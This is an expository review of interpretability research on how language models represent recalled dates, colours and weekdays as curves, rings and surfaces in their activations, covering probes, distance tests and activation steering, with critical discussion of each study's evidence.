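*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) studies dates that a model has to recall. Each prompt gave three people's birth dates through events from 1900 to 2000, as in "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", and asked who was the oldest. The team tested several shapes that the dates might form. For each shape, they calculated the distances it implies between dates, fitted a linear map from the activations to reproduce those distances as closely as possible, and measured the error on new prompts.

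In Llama-3.1-8B, the squared error was about 13% of the total squared distance for a semicircle, 15% for a straight line and 54% for separate clusters. The semicircle also fitted best in three smaller models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. In two of the three models without that training, every shape fitted poorly and a full circle fitted slightly better than the rest. Recalled dates therefore seem to lie on a curve as well, but the semicircle fits only slightly better than a straight line. The poor fit for clusters is weak evidence against them, because Tiblias and colleagues mapped the activations into three dimensions, where at most four clusters can be equally far apart, and their events have many more dates than that.

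### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the release year. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns the target, by searching for the functions of the year that a weighted sum can predict best. It works as follows:

1. Choose a function f₁ and weights w₁ together, so that f₁(z) is as close as possible to w₁·x + b₁ over the training examples. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise the method could choose a function that is 0 everywhere and predict it perfectly.
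2. Repeat this for f₂, f₃ and so on, with each new function uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function, run a regression the other way, predicting the activation from f(z). Its slope is a vector u, the direction in which the activation moves as the function rises.

The estimated curve is then u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …, which is the form of φ introduced earlier. The vectors w and u usually differ, because the weights in w must recover the function's values from the activation and cancel out everything else in it, while u describes where those values appear in the activation.

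Each round of the search minimises

Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The middle term is the usual ridge penalty on large weights. The last term is a smoothness penalty, which is zero for a straight-line function and grows quickly for one that wiggles, since f″ measures how sharply the function bends. Without it, the fitted function could follow quirks of particular songs in the training data. Modell builds each time function from short cubic pieces with 280 joints over 70 years, enough for it to change direction within a single year, so its smoothness depends on the penalty, whose strength he sets from the data.

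He applied the method to Llama-2-7B using two lists of names that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected, one of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and one of 17,381 places in the mainland United States. He used half of each list for training and half for testing. For the dates, the activations came from the last token of strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", which don't include the year, so the model had to recall it.

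For the works, the best-predicted function was almost exactly the release year, so the ordinary linear probe had already found the strongest part of the signal. The Manifold Probe adds weaker functions. For the places, the best function could be predicted more accurately than either latitude or longitude, and the top three were predicted much more accurately than the rest.

Modell then took the top five time functions and the top 32 place functions from layer 16 and applied a Varimax rotation to each set, which looks for combinations of the functions that are close to zero over most of the range. The rotation changes the axes without changing the curve or sheet. Each rotated time function concentrates on a particular period, and many of the rotated place functions concentrate on a single state. Modell concludes that the model linearly separates the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and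 many states, but only approximately. The R² values support that qualification, since the five rotated time functions score between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test works, while Gurnee and Tegmark's probe reached 0.79 for the release date in the same model.

### A smooth curve or a set of categories

A smooth curve could make the decades separable, since the parabola separates the 1960s from the years on either side. They would also be separable if the model had one direction for "sixties", another for "seventies" and so on, and represented no finer dates. A high R² for the year doesn't distinguish between these explanations because, as with countries and centuries, knowing only the decade would give an R² of about 0.98 if the works were spread evenly over the years.

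The scores show that the year is much easier to predict than other functions of the decade, so the decades are at least roughly in sequence. If the seven decades were equally distinct and unrelated, like the ten perpendicular temperatures in the earlier example, the year would be no easier to predict than any other function.

Whether that sequence is smooth depends on how activations change at the boundaries between decades. On a smooth curve, works from 1969 and 1970 have similar activations, whereas in a model with decade categories they are as far apart as works from 1961 and 1979. The smoothness penalty makes a sudden step at 1970 harder to see because the fitted function tends to round it off. Modell doesn't compare steps across decade boundaries with steps inside decades. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that could make this comparison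 for written years. It computes the vector from each year to the next between 1990 and 2024, in five languages and three date formats, and examines whether these vectors point the same way.

Another difficulty is that the Manifold Probe assumes the date is independent of everything else in the activation, but a song's style is related to its date. A disco song, for example, probably dates from the late 1970s. If Llama-2-7B has a direction for disco, a function of the year that peaks in those years becomes linearly predictable, even if the model doesn't represent the song's date. The same applies to any other genre, technology or star that was popular only briefly.

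Categories are the more natural explanation for places. State borders follow no simple function of latitude and longitude, and text often mentions states by name. Functions that concentrate on single states therefore suggest that the model represents state membership as well as a rougher position, much as Barenholtz found for countries. The evidence on years leans against categories, mainly because GPT-2 keeps years in order within decades, but that result is for written years.

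A model may also use both arrangements in one prompt. Tiblias and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences about people born on various days of the year. The activations at the end of the prompt formed a ring of dates when the question was who was born first, but separate clusters for the seasons when it was who was born in spring.

### Steering the release year

Modell also tested whether moving an activation along the curve changes the date the model gives. At every layer, he fitted a curve with three functions. He chose 1,400 works from the test half, 200 from each decade, and wrote a prompt about the release date of each. For each target year z between 1950 and 2020, he added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title. Across 32 layers, this came to 2,240 interventions per prompt. He measured success as the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within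 two years of the target.

The interventions worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. By then, attention has probably carried the date from the title to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the year, so a change at the title comes too late. Success also depended heavily on the target. Steering towards the 1950s interfered with the model's ability to give a year at all, while steering towards other targets hardly affected it.

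This evidence is much broader than Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence for their time neuron, which they tested on three titles and one digit of the year. The predicted years tended to follow the target from year to year, so the intervention seems to do more than switch between decades. But Modell claims only "some success", and he didn't compare the curve with a single straight direction, such as the one from an ordinary probe. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses activations in this region to date a work, but steering along a straight line might have worked just as well. The decade functions also come from layer 16, just after the sharp drop, so part of what the probe detects there may have little effect on the year the model writes.

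## Whether distances between colours and between dates are kept

A curve can put values in the right order without preserving the distances between them. To preserve distances, equal differences between values must take up equal lengths along the curve. GPT-2's curve of years doesn't do this on the ordinary calendar scale, since the gaps between recent years are larger. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this logarithmic scale, where the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

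Modell and colleagues chose this logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed, which weakens the result. Any ordered curve preserves distance on some scale, because one can always define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. The match is still informative because the logarithmic formula is simple, but a test of distance is stronger when the scale is fixed in advance, as it is for colours and days of the year.

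### Measuring distance between colours

*Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, a 2023 paper on language models, follows the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in describing colour by three dimensions: hue, saturation and intensity. Hue separates red from green, saturation is the distance from grey, and intensity runs from dark to light. The wavelengths of visible light form a line from red to violet, but people also see purples and magentas, which are mixtures of light from the two ends and match no single wavelength. These colours join violet back to red, so hue forms a loop, and researchers measure it as an angle.

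On a loop, the distance between two values is the shorter way round:

d(x, y) = min(|x − y|, 360° − |x − y|)

Hues at 10° and 350° are therefore 20° apart. The same formula works for dates, with 365 days in place of 360°, so 31 December is one day from 1 January.

Greys have no hue, so studies can't compare all colours by hue alone. Many instead use CIELAB, a system with three coordinates, designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. Under controlled conditions, a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

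### From similarity to path length

Modell and colleagues state two hypotheses about how a model might represent a quantity such as the date. Both concern the directions of vectors, so each one has length 1.

1. Continuous correspondence: each date z has its own direction φ(z), and φ changes continuously with the date. The resulting curve or ring may be stretched or bent.
2. Similarity reflects distance: for nearby dates, the cosine similarity of the two directions depends only on the distance d between the dates, and falls as d grows. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

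As a formula, the hypothesis about similarity is φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d²), where the slope g′(0) is negative. The function g is the same everywhere, so a difference of one day lowers the similarity as much in March as in October. From the two hypotheses together, Modell and colleagues prove that

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the quantity

The square root is a constant, the length of curve per day, so the 31 days from 1 March to 1 April cover the same length of curve as any other 31 days.

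The proof divides a route into small steps and adds up their lengths. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice their similarity. Over a short step, the similarity is roughly 1 + g′(0)d², so the length of the step on the curve is roughly √(−2g′(0)) times d. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the step, so the total error approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

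Suppose each day of the year is a vector of length 1, and consecutive days have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Consecutive days are then √0.0004, or 0.02, apart, and the ring of 365 days is 7.3 long. A flat circle of such vectors can be at most 2π, or about 6.28, long, so this ring would have to bend into further dimensions. Distances along the ring could still match the time between dates exactly.

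The theorem doesn't cover straight-line distances between values that are far apart. A bend can shorten these distances, as it does on the helix of temperatures. The hypothesis about similarity already assumes even spacing between neighbours, so the theorem can't show that a real model keeps distances, and this has to be measured.

### Days of the year and colour names

For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues used a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which gives each text a single vector. Developers usually train such models to give similar texts similar vectors, so distances between these vectors are more likely to be meaningful than distances inside a chat model, where the results may not hold.

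The inputs for dates were "1st January", "2nd January" and so on through the year. Modell and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour network, as they had when comparing years, to measure the distance along the ring between each pair of dates. These distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. The cosine similarities didn't fit the calendar for dates far apart, which is consistent with the theorem.

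The correlation of 0.97 is good evidence that the months are evenly spaced, but much weaker evidence about the days within them. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle and every day of a month sat at the same point, the correlation would also be about 0.97.

The distances generally fitted only after Modell and colleagues projected the vectors onto a few principal components. They doubt that the rest of each vector is noise, because it often has clear structure too. For dates, some of that structure could reflect the day of the month, since "1st March" and "1st October" both contain "1st".

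The colour names came from an online survey by the web comic *xkcd*, in which people typed their own names for colours shown on their screens. Modell and colleagues put each name into the prompt "The color of the object is … What color is the object?" The vectors formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. But they call the match between distances and hue only "weakly plausible".

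They had also filtered the list, removing colours with saturation below 0.4 or brightness above 0.8, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour, such as fruits and gemstones, and some further outliers. Leaving out greyish colours is reasonable, since their hue is poorly defined. Leaving out fruits and gemstones removes the harder test of whether "emerald" falls among the greens when the name contains no colour word. Removing outliers would make almost any loop look cleaner.

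Shared words could also produce much of the loop. Suppose the vectors for red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple were all at right angles to each other, so that no two were closer than any others, and the vector for a compound such as "yellow-green" lay between the vectors for its two words. People mostly make such compounds from neighbouring hues, so the names would still form a loop in the right order. Repeating the test without compound names would show how much of the loop depends on them.

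### Earlier tests of text-only models

Before the work on manifolds, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether a model can learn from text alone how colours relate. They compared the representations of single-word colour terms in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with the matching colours in CIELAB. They checked whether the distances between terms ranked in the same order in both spaces, and whether a linear map could carry one space onto the other. Both methods showed a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. The differences were partly related to how often a colour word occurs in fixed phrases, such as "white wine".

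Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested models' written answers rather than their activations. The data were 367 colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers. Each prompt contained the codes and names of six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of colour space, such as the shades of red. The model had to name the colour for a code from a different region, such as the code for navy blue.

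Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so a model could answer from memory. As a control, Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This gave every name a new code but preserved the distances between colours. In another version, they assigned the names to codes at random, which changed the distances too. The table gives the share of correct answers for GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 model.

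| Model and measure | True codes | Rotated codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), first answer | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2, any of three answers | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), first answer | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3, any of three answers | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

GPT-3 did as well with rotated codes as with true ones, and much worse with random ones, so it used the relations between colours as well as any codes it remembered. Its wrong answers were often close. When it gave a colour name, it was on average 96 units from the right one in RGB space, against 175 for a name picked at random. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares the 34% with a chance level of 13%, but the 13% is GPT-3's score with random codes. Picking one of the 367 names at random would score close to 0.

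The scoring makes this a coarse test of distance. An answer of "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but "wine" counted as wrong for "dark red". Since red, green and blue were always in the prompt, a model could get many of its points by finding the nearest of the six main colours. Patel and Pavlick note that a rough sense of which numbers are close together may be enough for the colours they tested.

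### The colour surface in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19. A hex code writes the three RGB numbers in base 16, so pure red is FF0000. In a PCA plot, the activations lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface. Hue changes around the bowl and lightness along its side.

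Hex codes avoid the problem of shared colour words, because the prompts contain no names. But codes that share characters often stand for similar colours, which makes it hard to separate colour from spelling. Comparing pairs such as 7F0000 and 800000 would help, because they are almost the same dark red but begin with different characters. The last token also comes just before the model names the colour, so the surface may reflect the colour names the model might give as well as the colour itself.

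Bhalla and colleagues also steered the model. They divided the hues into equal bins, computed a centroid for each bin, and marked evenly spaced points on the straight lines between neighbouring centroids. They shifted the layer 19 activation of one prompt to each point and recorded the probabilities of seven colour words, from "red" to "purple". The probabilities changed smoothly from point to point, so the model uses this part of its activations to name colours.

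However, smooth changes don't show that the model keeps distances. Blending the activation for red into the one for orange could shift the probabilities gradually even if the model had only separate colour categories. Bhalla and colleagues describe nearby points as having similar meanings, which doesn't imply that the points are evenly spaced.

### Comparisons with human colour vision

In October 2026, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo made a more direct comparison in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They ran colour names through six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the activations of each name's tokens. At every layer, they compared the distances between names with the distances between the same colours in CIELAB. Their score is 1 when the two patterns of near and far are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It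 doesn't require exact proportions, so this test is easier to pass than the one on dates.

Even so, the scores were low. On a sample of English names, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.21 at its best layer and 0.07 at its last. The best layer for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B was layer 0, the model's input, before attention has combined any words. There, "dark green" and "light green" are close largely because they share the word "green".

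The scores support this explanation, because the models place colours much better when the name includes the category as a basic colour term. Loyola and colleagues counted eleven such terms in English, including red, brown and pink. In Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score was 0.36 for names with a basic term, such as "bright red", and 0.09 for names without one, such as "dull teal". The gap was similar in the other text-only models.

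Names borrowed from objects and scenes are harder still. Loyola and colleagues also used names that members of the public had invented, such as "olive oil", "sand love" and "garden's darkest night". Low scores on these names aren't entirely due to flaws in the model. One person chose each name for one exact shade, and other people might pick quite different colours for "sand love", so the names don't determine the distances between the shades and no representation of them could match those distances.

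Colour can be easy to read from activations even when the distances between colours are poorly preserved. A linear probe separated warm colours from cool ones with 95.0% accuracy at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B and 96.7% at layer 6 of Mistral-7B. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers that match human perception more closely also do better on such tasks. Their evidence is weak, because only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

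Loyola and colleagues found that the models' distances between colours agree better across languages than with human vision. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement between languages in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.71 at the input and 0.56 at the last layer. The researchers conclude that the models learn how languages organise colour words rather than how people see colours. Part of the agreement at the input may come from shared words, such as "navy", which also appears among the Portuguese names.

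These results may differ from the neat surface that Bhalla and colleagues found in the same Llama model because the two studies measured different things. Loyola and colleagues used the whole activation, which also represents "olive oil" as a food. Bhalla and colleagues plotted a few principal components for prompts that differed only in the colour code. The model could arrange colours sensibly within those few dimensions while other meanings largely determine distances in the whole activation. The choice of token also affected the scores. When Loyola and colleagues used only the last token of each name, the best score for Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.20 to 0.03, while Llama's rose from 0.21 to 0.24.

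Models that accept images can be tested without colour names in the input. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) covers three of them, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The study took 100 evenly spaced hues from the standard HSV colour wheel and computed a centroid for each from images of coloured shapes. The centroids form a continuous loop, but the greens are bunched together. The similarity between two hues falls until they are about 90° apart, reaches a minimum further on and then rises again. Haiku's character counts show a similar ripple.

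The paper attributes the bunching to language, because the hues that people call "green" end up close together. But equal steps on the HSV wheel don't look equal to people either, and neighbouring greens are especially hard to tell apart. Some of the bunching could therefore bring the models closer to human vision. Comparing the same centroids with CIELAB would help separate the two explanations.

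The uneven spacing is related to how the models judge colours. In one task, the models saw between 4 and 12 coloured squares and had to choose the one most similar to a target. Their confidence correlated more strongly with the similarity between the centroids (0.78 to 0.84) than with distance on the colour wheel (0.60 to 0.66). The centroids also affect what the models report. Replacing one colour's direction with another's in the activations for photographs made the models report the new colour in 85% to 96% of trials, depending on the model.

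## Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

A comparison of distances covers only the values that researchers have plotted. Several language models place the seven weekdays in order around a ring, and plots usually join the days with a smooth line. Points on that line may represent something, such as Monday evening or the early hours of Tuesday, or the line may only be drawn to connect the seven days.

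### What a continuous ring requires

A continuous representation has to meet two demands:

1. Occupied gaps: real inputs land between the named days, as "late on Monday" should if the ring represents time.
2. Graded effects: an activation in a gap affects the later layers as an in-between value would. If the point for Monday stands for midday, moving halfway to Tuesday should make the model respond as if it were about midnight.

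Seven points on a circle do not by themselves show that a model represents anything between Monday and Tuesday. Suppose a model gives each weekday a vector of length 1, at right angles to the other six. Projected onto a suitable plane, the seven vectors form a regular heptagon in calendar order, and a different plane gives one in alphabetical order. A smooth closed curve can be drawn through all seven vectors in either order, but no input lands between them, and the later layers could treat every point on the curve as the nearest day.

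Real weekday rings have more structure than this. PCA finds them without any information about the calendar, so the representations of neighbouring days must be more alike than those of distant days. This is evidence that the seven days are ordered, but the model could still represent nothing between one day and the next.

### How the rings came to light

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month rings in GPT-2 small with the same search that found the curve of years. Out of 1,000 clusters of SAE features, the weekdays ranked 9th and the months 28th on the two automatic scores combined. The SAE for Mistral 7B had 65,536 features, too many for the same clustering method. The team instead linked each feature to the two others with the most similar directions, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and counted each group that stayed connected as a cluster. They inspected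 about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters by hand and found weekdays and months again.

As with the years, the rings usually appear in the principal components after the first. They get wider as the cluster becomes more active, so Engels and colleagues think the shape is closer to a cone. Around the rings, they saw the days at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbouring days or months.

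The plots for Mistral contain some exceptions, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. These are real inputs, but "weekend" means both days, not a moment between them. A model that associates the word equally with Saturday and Sunday could place it there without representing time as continuous.

The team therefore tested for continuity separately. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took the activations at layer 30 of 32, and projected them onto the plane of the unmodified weekday names. The early phrases moved towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. This suggests that there are meaningful points between the weekdays, but the team didn't try phrases unrelated to time, which might move the points just as far, or test whether the shift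 affects anything the model does later.

### Steering along a fitted curve

The strongest case for graded effects comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B simple arithmetic questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer, in layer 28 of 32, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) that passes exactly through every average. For weekdays and months, the curve is a closed loop.

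They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The distance between two such lists p and q is

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The outputs also form a ring, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the remainder to its neighbours.

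The team compared distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. They then steered the model from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output was from the nearest point on the output curve, then added up these distances. The table gives both sets of results.

| Quantity | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Total deviation, along the curve | Total deviation, straight line |
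|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. For all four quantities, the activations they found lay closer to the fitted activation curve than a straight line did.

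These results are good evidence that the curve is a better route for steering than one long straight line, but weaker evidence about the gaps between neighbouring values. For letters and ages, almost any two curves with the values in the same order would give a high correlation, because distance along a curve is a sum of steps and uneven steps tend to average out. If the steps between 91 ages varied at random by about 30% on each curve, the correlation would typically still be above 0.99. For weekdays, the team added four points between each pair of days, but took them from the fitted curves, not from prompts.

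The smooth order of answers also follows partly from how the curve was constructed. A curve from Monday to Thursday that passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday should produce those answers on the way. A chain of short straight lines from each centroid to the next would pass through the same centroids. Steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation. This difference may account for some of the unrelated tokens.

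*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes seven clusters arranged in a circle, in both the activations and the outputs, with a path fitted through them. Under this description, the gaps between the clusters could be empty.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) drew random points from splines for weekdays and years, including points between centroids. They mixed each point into a model's activations and scored the text that the model then wrote. The splines performed about as well as the best of the other methods. But the scores measure whether the text stays on the topic and covers its range, so a point between Monday and Tuesday can score well if the text mentions any weekday, even if the model doesn't treat the point as a time between the two.

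### Steering at layer 2

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested both demands on the weekday ring in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026). They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and built the ring with the same kind of spline, but steered at layer 2, which leaves nearly the whole network to process the change. Their prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation at "Monday" around the ring in equal steps and measured the effects at the full stop.

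Equal steps barely changed the output and the late-layer activations near each weekday, but changed them rapidly between weekdays. The response looked like a staircase with seven flat sections, and the jumps between them became sharper in later layers. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, as it had for Wurgaft and colleagues.

The team also measured how sensitive the layer 28 activation was to small changes at layer 2, at points on and around the ring. They used the Jacobian, a table showing how much each coordinate at layer 28 changes for a tiny change in each coordinate at layer 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures how strongly layer 28 responds on average to small changes in all directions. The norm had seven minima, one at each day of the week. These low-sensitivity areas extended towards the centre of the ring and outwards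 beyond it, like the spokes of a wheel.

The differences in overall sensitivity are small, even though the spokes stand out on a map. The norm was 1.12 times as high between the days as at them in Llama, and 1.30 times as high in Mistral-7B. For changes along the ring, the ratios were 3.71 and 6.68. These larger ratios reflect the staircase, since a response that is flat near both days has to rise steeply somewhere between them. Random directions at right angles to the ring give more independent evidence, and there the ratios were only 1.09 and 1.25. GPT-2 XL had a ratio of 1.34 along the ring and about 1 in every other direction, so it shows a weak staircase but no clear spokes.

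Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that a model produces such activations naturally, an idea from work on activation plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word and moved the early activation at that word in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in", the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly even rate. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, and randomly initialised models had none.

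*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) adds that artificial activations built from SAE features lack the plateaus that surround real ones. This supports using low sensitivity to test whether an activation is natural. However, Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in several families of models but not in Gemma, whose own activations are just as natural. Gupta and colleagues accept that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign.

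### Time of day

Time of day is the most obvious thing that could lie between one weekday and the next. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts of the form "It was 7pm on Monday", with 22 different hours and all seven days, and applied PCA to the activations at the weekday. The first component almost entirely tracked the hour, and the second and third contained the weekday ring. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the centroids for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring, so Llama represents the hour mostly in a separate direction.

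The remaining 0.2% did produce the shift that Engels and colleagues had seen. Early hours moved a weekday towards the previous day and late hours moved it towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If position on the ring advanced evenly with time and each weekday's centroid marked midday, 11pm would be about 24 degrees past the centroid.

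As a control, the team replaced the times with phrases about weather and mood. "Very rainy" and "notably dusty" moved the weekdays about as far as the time phrases did. So a small shift doesn't show that position on the ring encodes the time, although the regular order of the shifts, from early to late, still needs an explanation.

The next experiment tested for graded effects. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The team calculated the model's average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards Tuesday or Thursday, at each layer from 2 to 28. The average predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

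This null result could mean that the intervention was too weak, or that the model doesn't use the weekday's activation to predict the hour. A second intervention makes both explanations unlikely. The team took the difference between activations for late and early times, removed the part along the ring, and shifted the activation at the same token by the same distance in the remaining direction. This moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while a random shift of the same length had almost no effect. The weekday's activation therefore influences the predicted hour, but not through its position on the ring.

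### Uncertainty about the day

A point between Monday and Tuesday might instead mean "Monday or Tuesday, probably Monday". This reading would fit the outputs that Wurgaft and colleagues observed well, since steering between two days split the probability between them.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Their main set covered every pair of weekdays at five levels of confidence, ranging from "always" on the first day and "never" on the second to the reverse. They measured the activation at the final full stop because the model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" cannot reflect later words.

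When a sentence left it uncertain which of two days was meant, most activations stayed close to one day's spoke and moved inwards, towards the centre of the ring. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence left no doubt about the day, and their angle from the nearest spoke was almost unchanged. As the wording shifted towards the other day, activations appeared on that day's spoke and moved outwards. If uncertainty moved activations around the ring, an even split between Monday and Wednesday should put them near Tuesday.

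Averaging could easily have hidden this result. If half the activations for an even split lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, their centroid falls in the gap, where there may be no activations at all. The team avoided this by separating the two groups before averaging. The pattern was the same in five more sets of prompts, which expressed confidence in other ways, including percentages and odds.

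The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days such as Monday and Tuesday, because their spokes were too close together in the five further sets for the groups to separate cleanly. The inward movement is clear for pairs two or three days apart, and the team infers that neighbouring days follow the same pattern.

Wurgaft and colleagues had already found that uncertainty has its own dimension. In Llama-3.1-70B, they grouped weekday sums by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed rings arranged roughly like a cylinder. Steering around one of these rings still changed the day in order. This agrees with the later finding that the angle identifies the day while uncertainty changes something else.

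### Weekdays in ordinary text

Time and uncertainty are only two possible meanings for the gaps. To look for others, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and projected the rest onto it.

The activations for each weekday were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the clouds of activations overlapped. This overlap may not mean that the gaps between days are occupied, because the spread could come from the preceding text moving all seven days in the same direction. For example, a sentence from a news report might shift "Monday" to the left, and would have shifted "Friday" the same way in its place.

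The team checked this by making seven versions of every excerpt, identical except for the final weekday, and subtracting the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes any shift that the seven days share but not a rotation, because rotating a ring about its centre leaves the average in place. If a mention of midnight moved every day a little way around the ring, the movement would still be visible. After the subtraction, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven separate clusters, so context mostly shifts the whole ring and rarely rotates it.

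English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night", but the excerpts stop at the weekday. The test would therefore miss any activation between Monday and Tuesday that appeared at the word "night". Such an activation would probably be hard to find, because the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday.

### How far the objections go

The clash between smooth and step-like steering has a fairly simple explanation. Near the end of a network, the model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the activation's values. Halfway between the activations for two answers, each score is therefore roughly halfway between its two values, and probability moves smoothly from one answer to the other. The same would happen with "Monday" and "cabbage", so smooth steering at layer 28 is poor evidence that anything lies between two days. Wurgaft and colleagues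 chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer, which makes sense for controlling outputs but makes the test of continuity easier to pass.

The two teams also steered representations of different days. In a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", the curve at layer 28 represents the answer, Wednesday, while the ring at layer 2 represents the day in the question. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on these questions, the response changed in steps when they steered the question's weekday and smoothly when they steered the answer. The contrast therefore isn't due to a difference in prompts, but the two interventions differed in both layer and token.

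Layer 2 has the opposite weakness, because the activation at "Monday" still depends heavily on the token itself this early in the network, and there are only seven such tokens. A staircase at this layer might show only that the model distinguishes seven words, and a continuous representation of time could develop in later layers. The experiment on the predicted hour is the best answer to this objection, because it found no effect of ring position at any of the layers it covered, from 2 to 28.

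Weekday names could also produce the staircase at the output, because steering around the ring strongly changes the scores for "Monday", "Tuesday" and the rest even when a weekday is very unlikely to be the next word. Gupta and colleagues removed all 14 weekday tokens, seven with a leading space and seven without, and recalculated the output probabilities. The effect became much smaller, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern. Weekday names therefore account for much of the effect's size, but not all of it.

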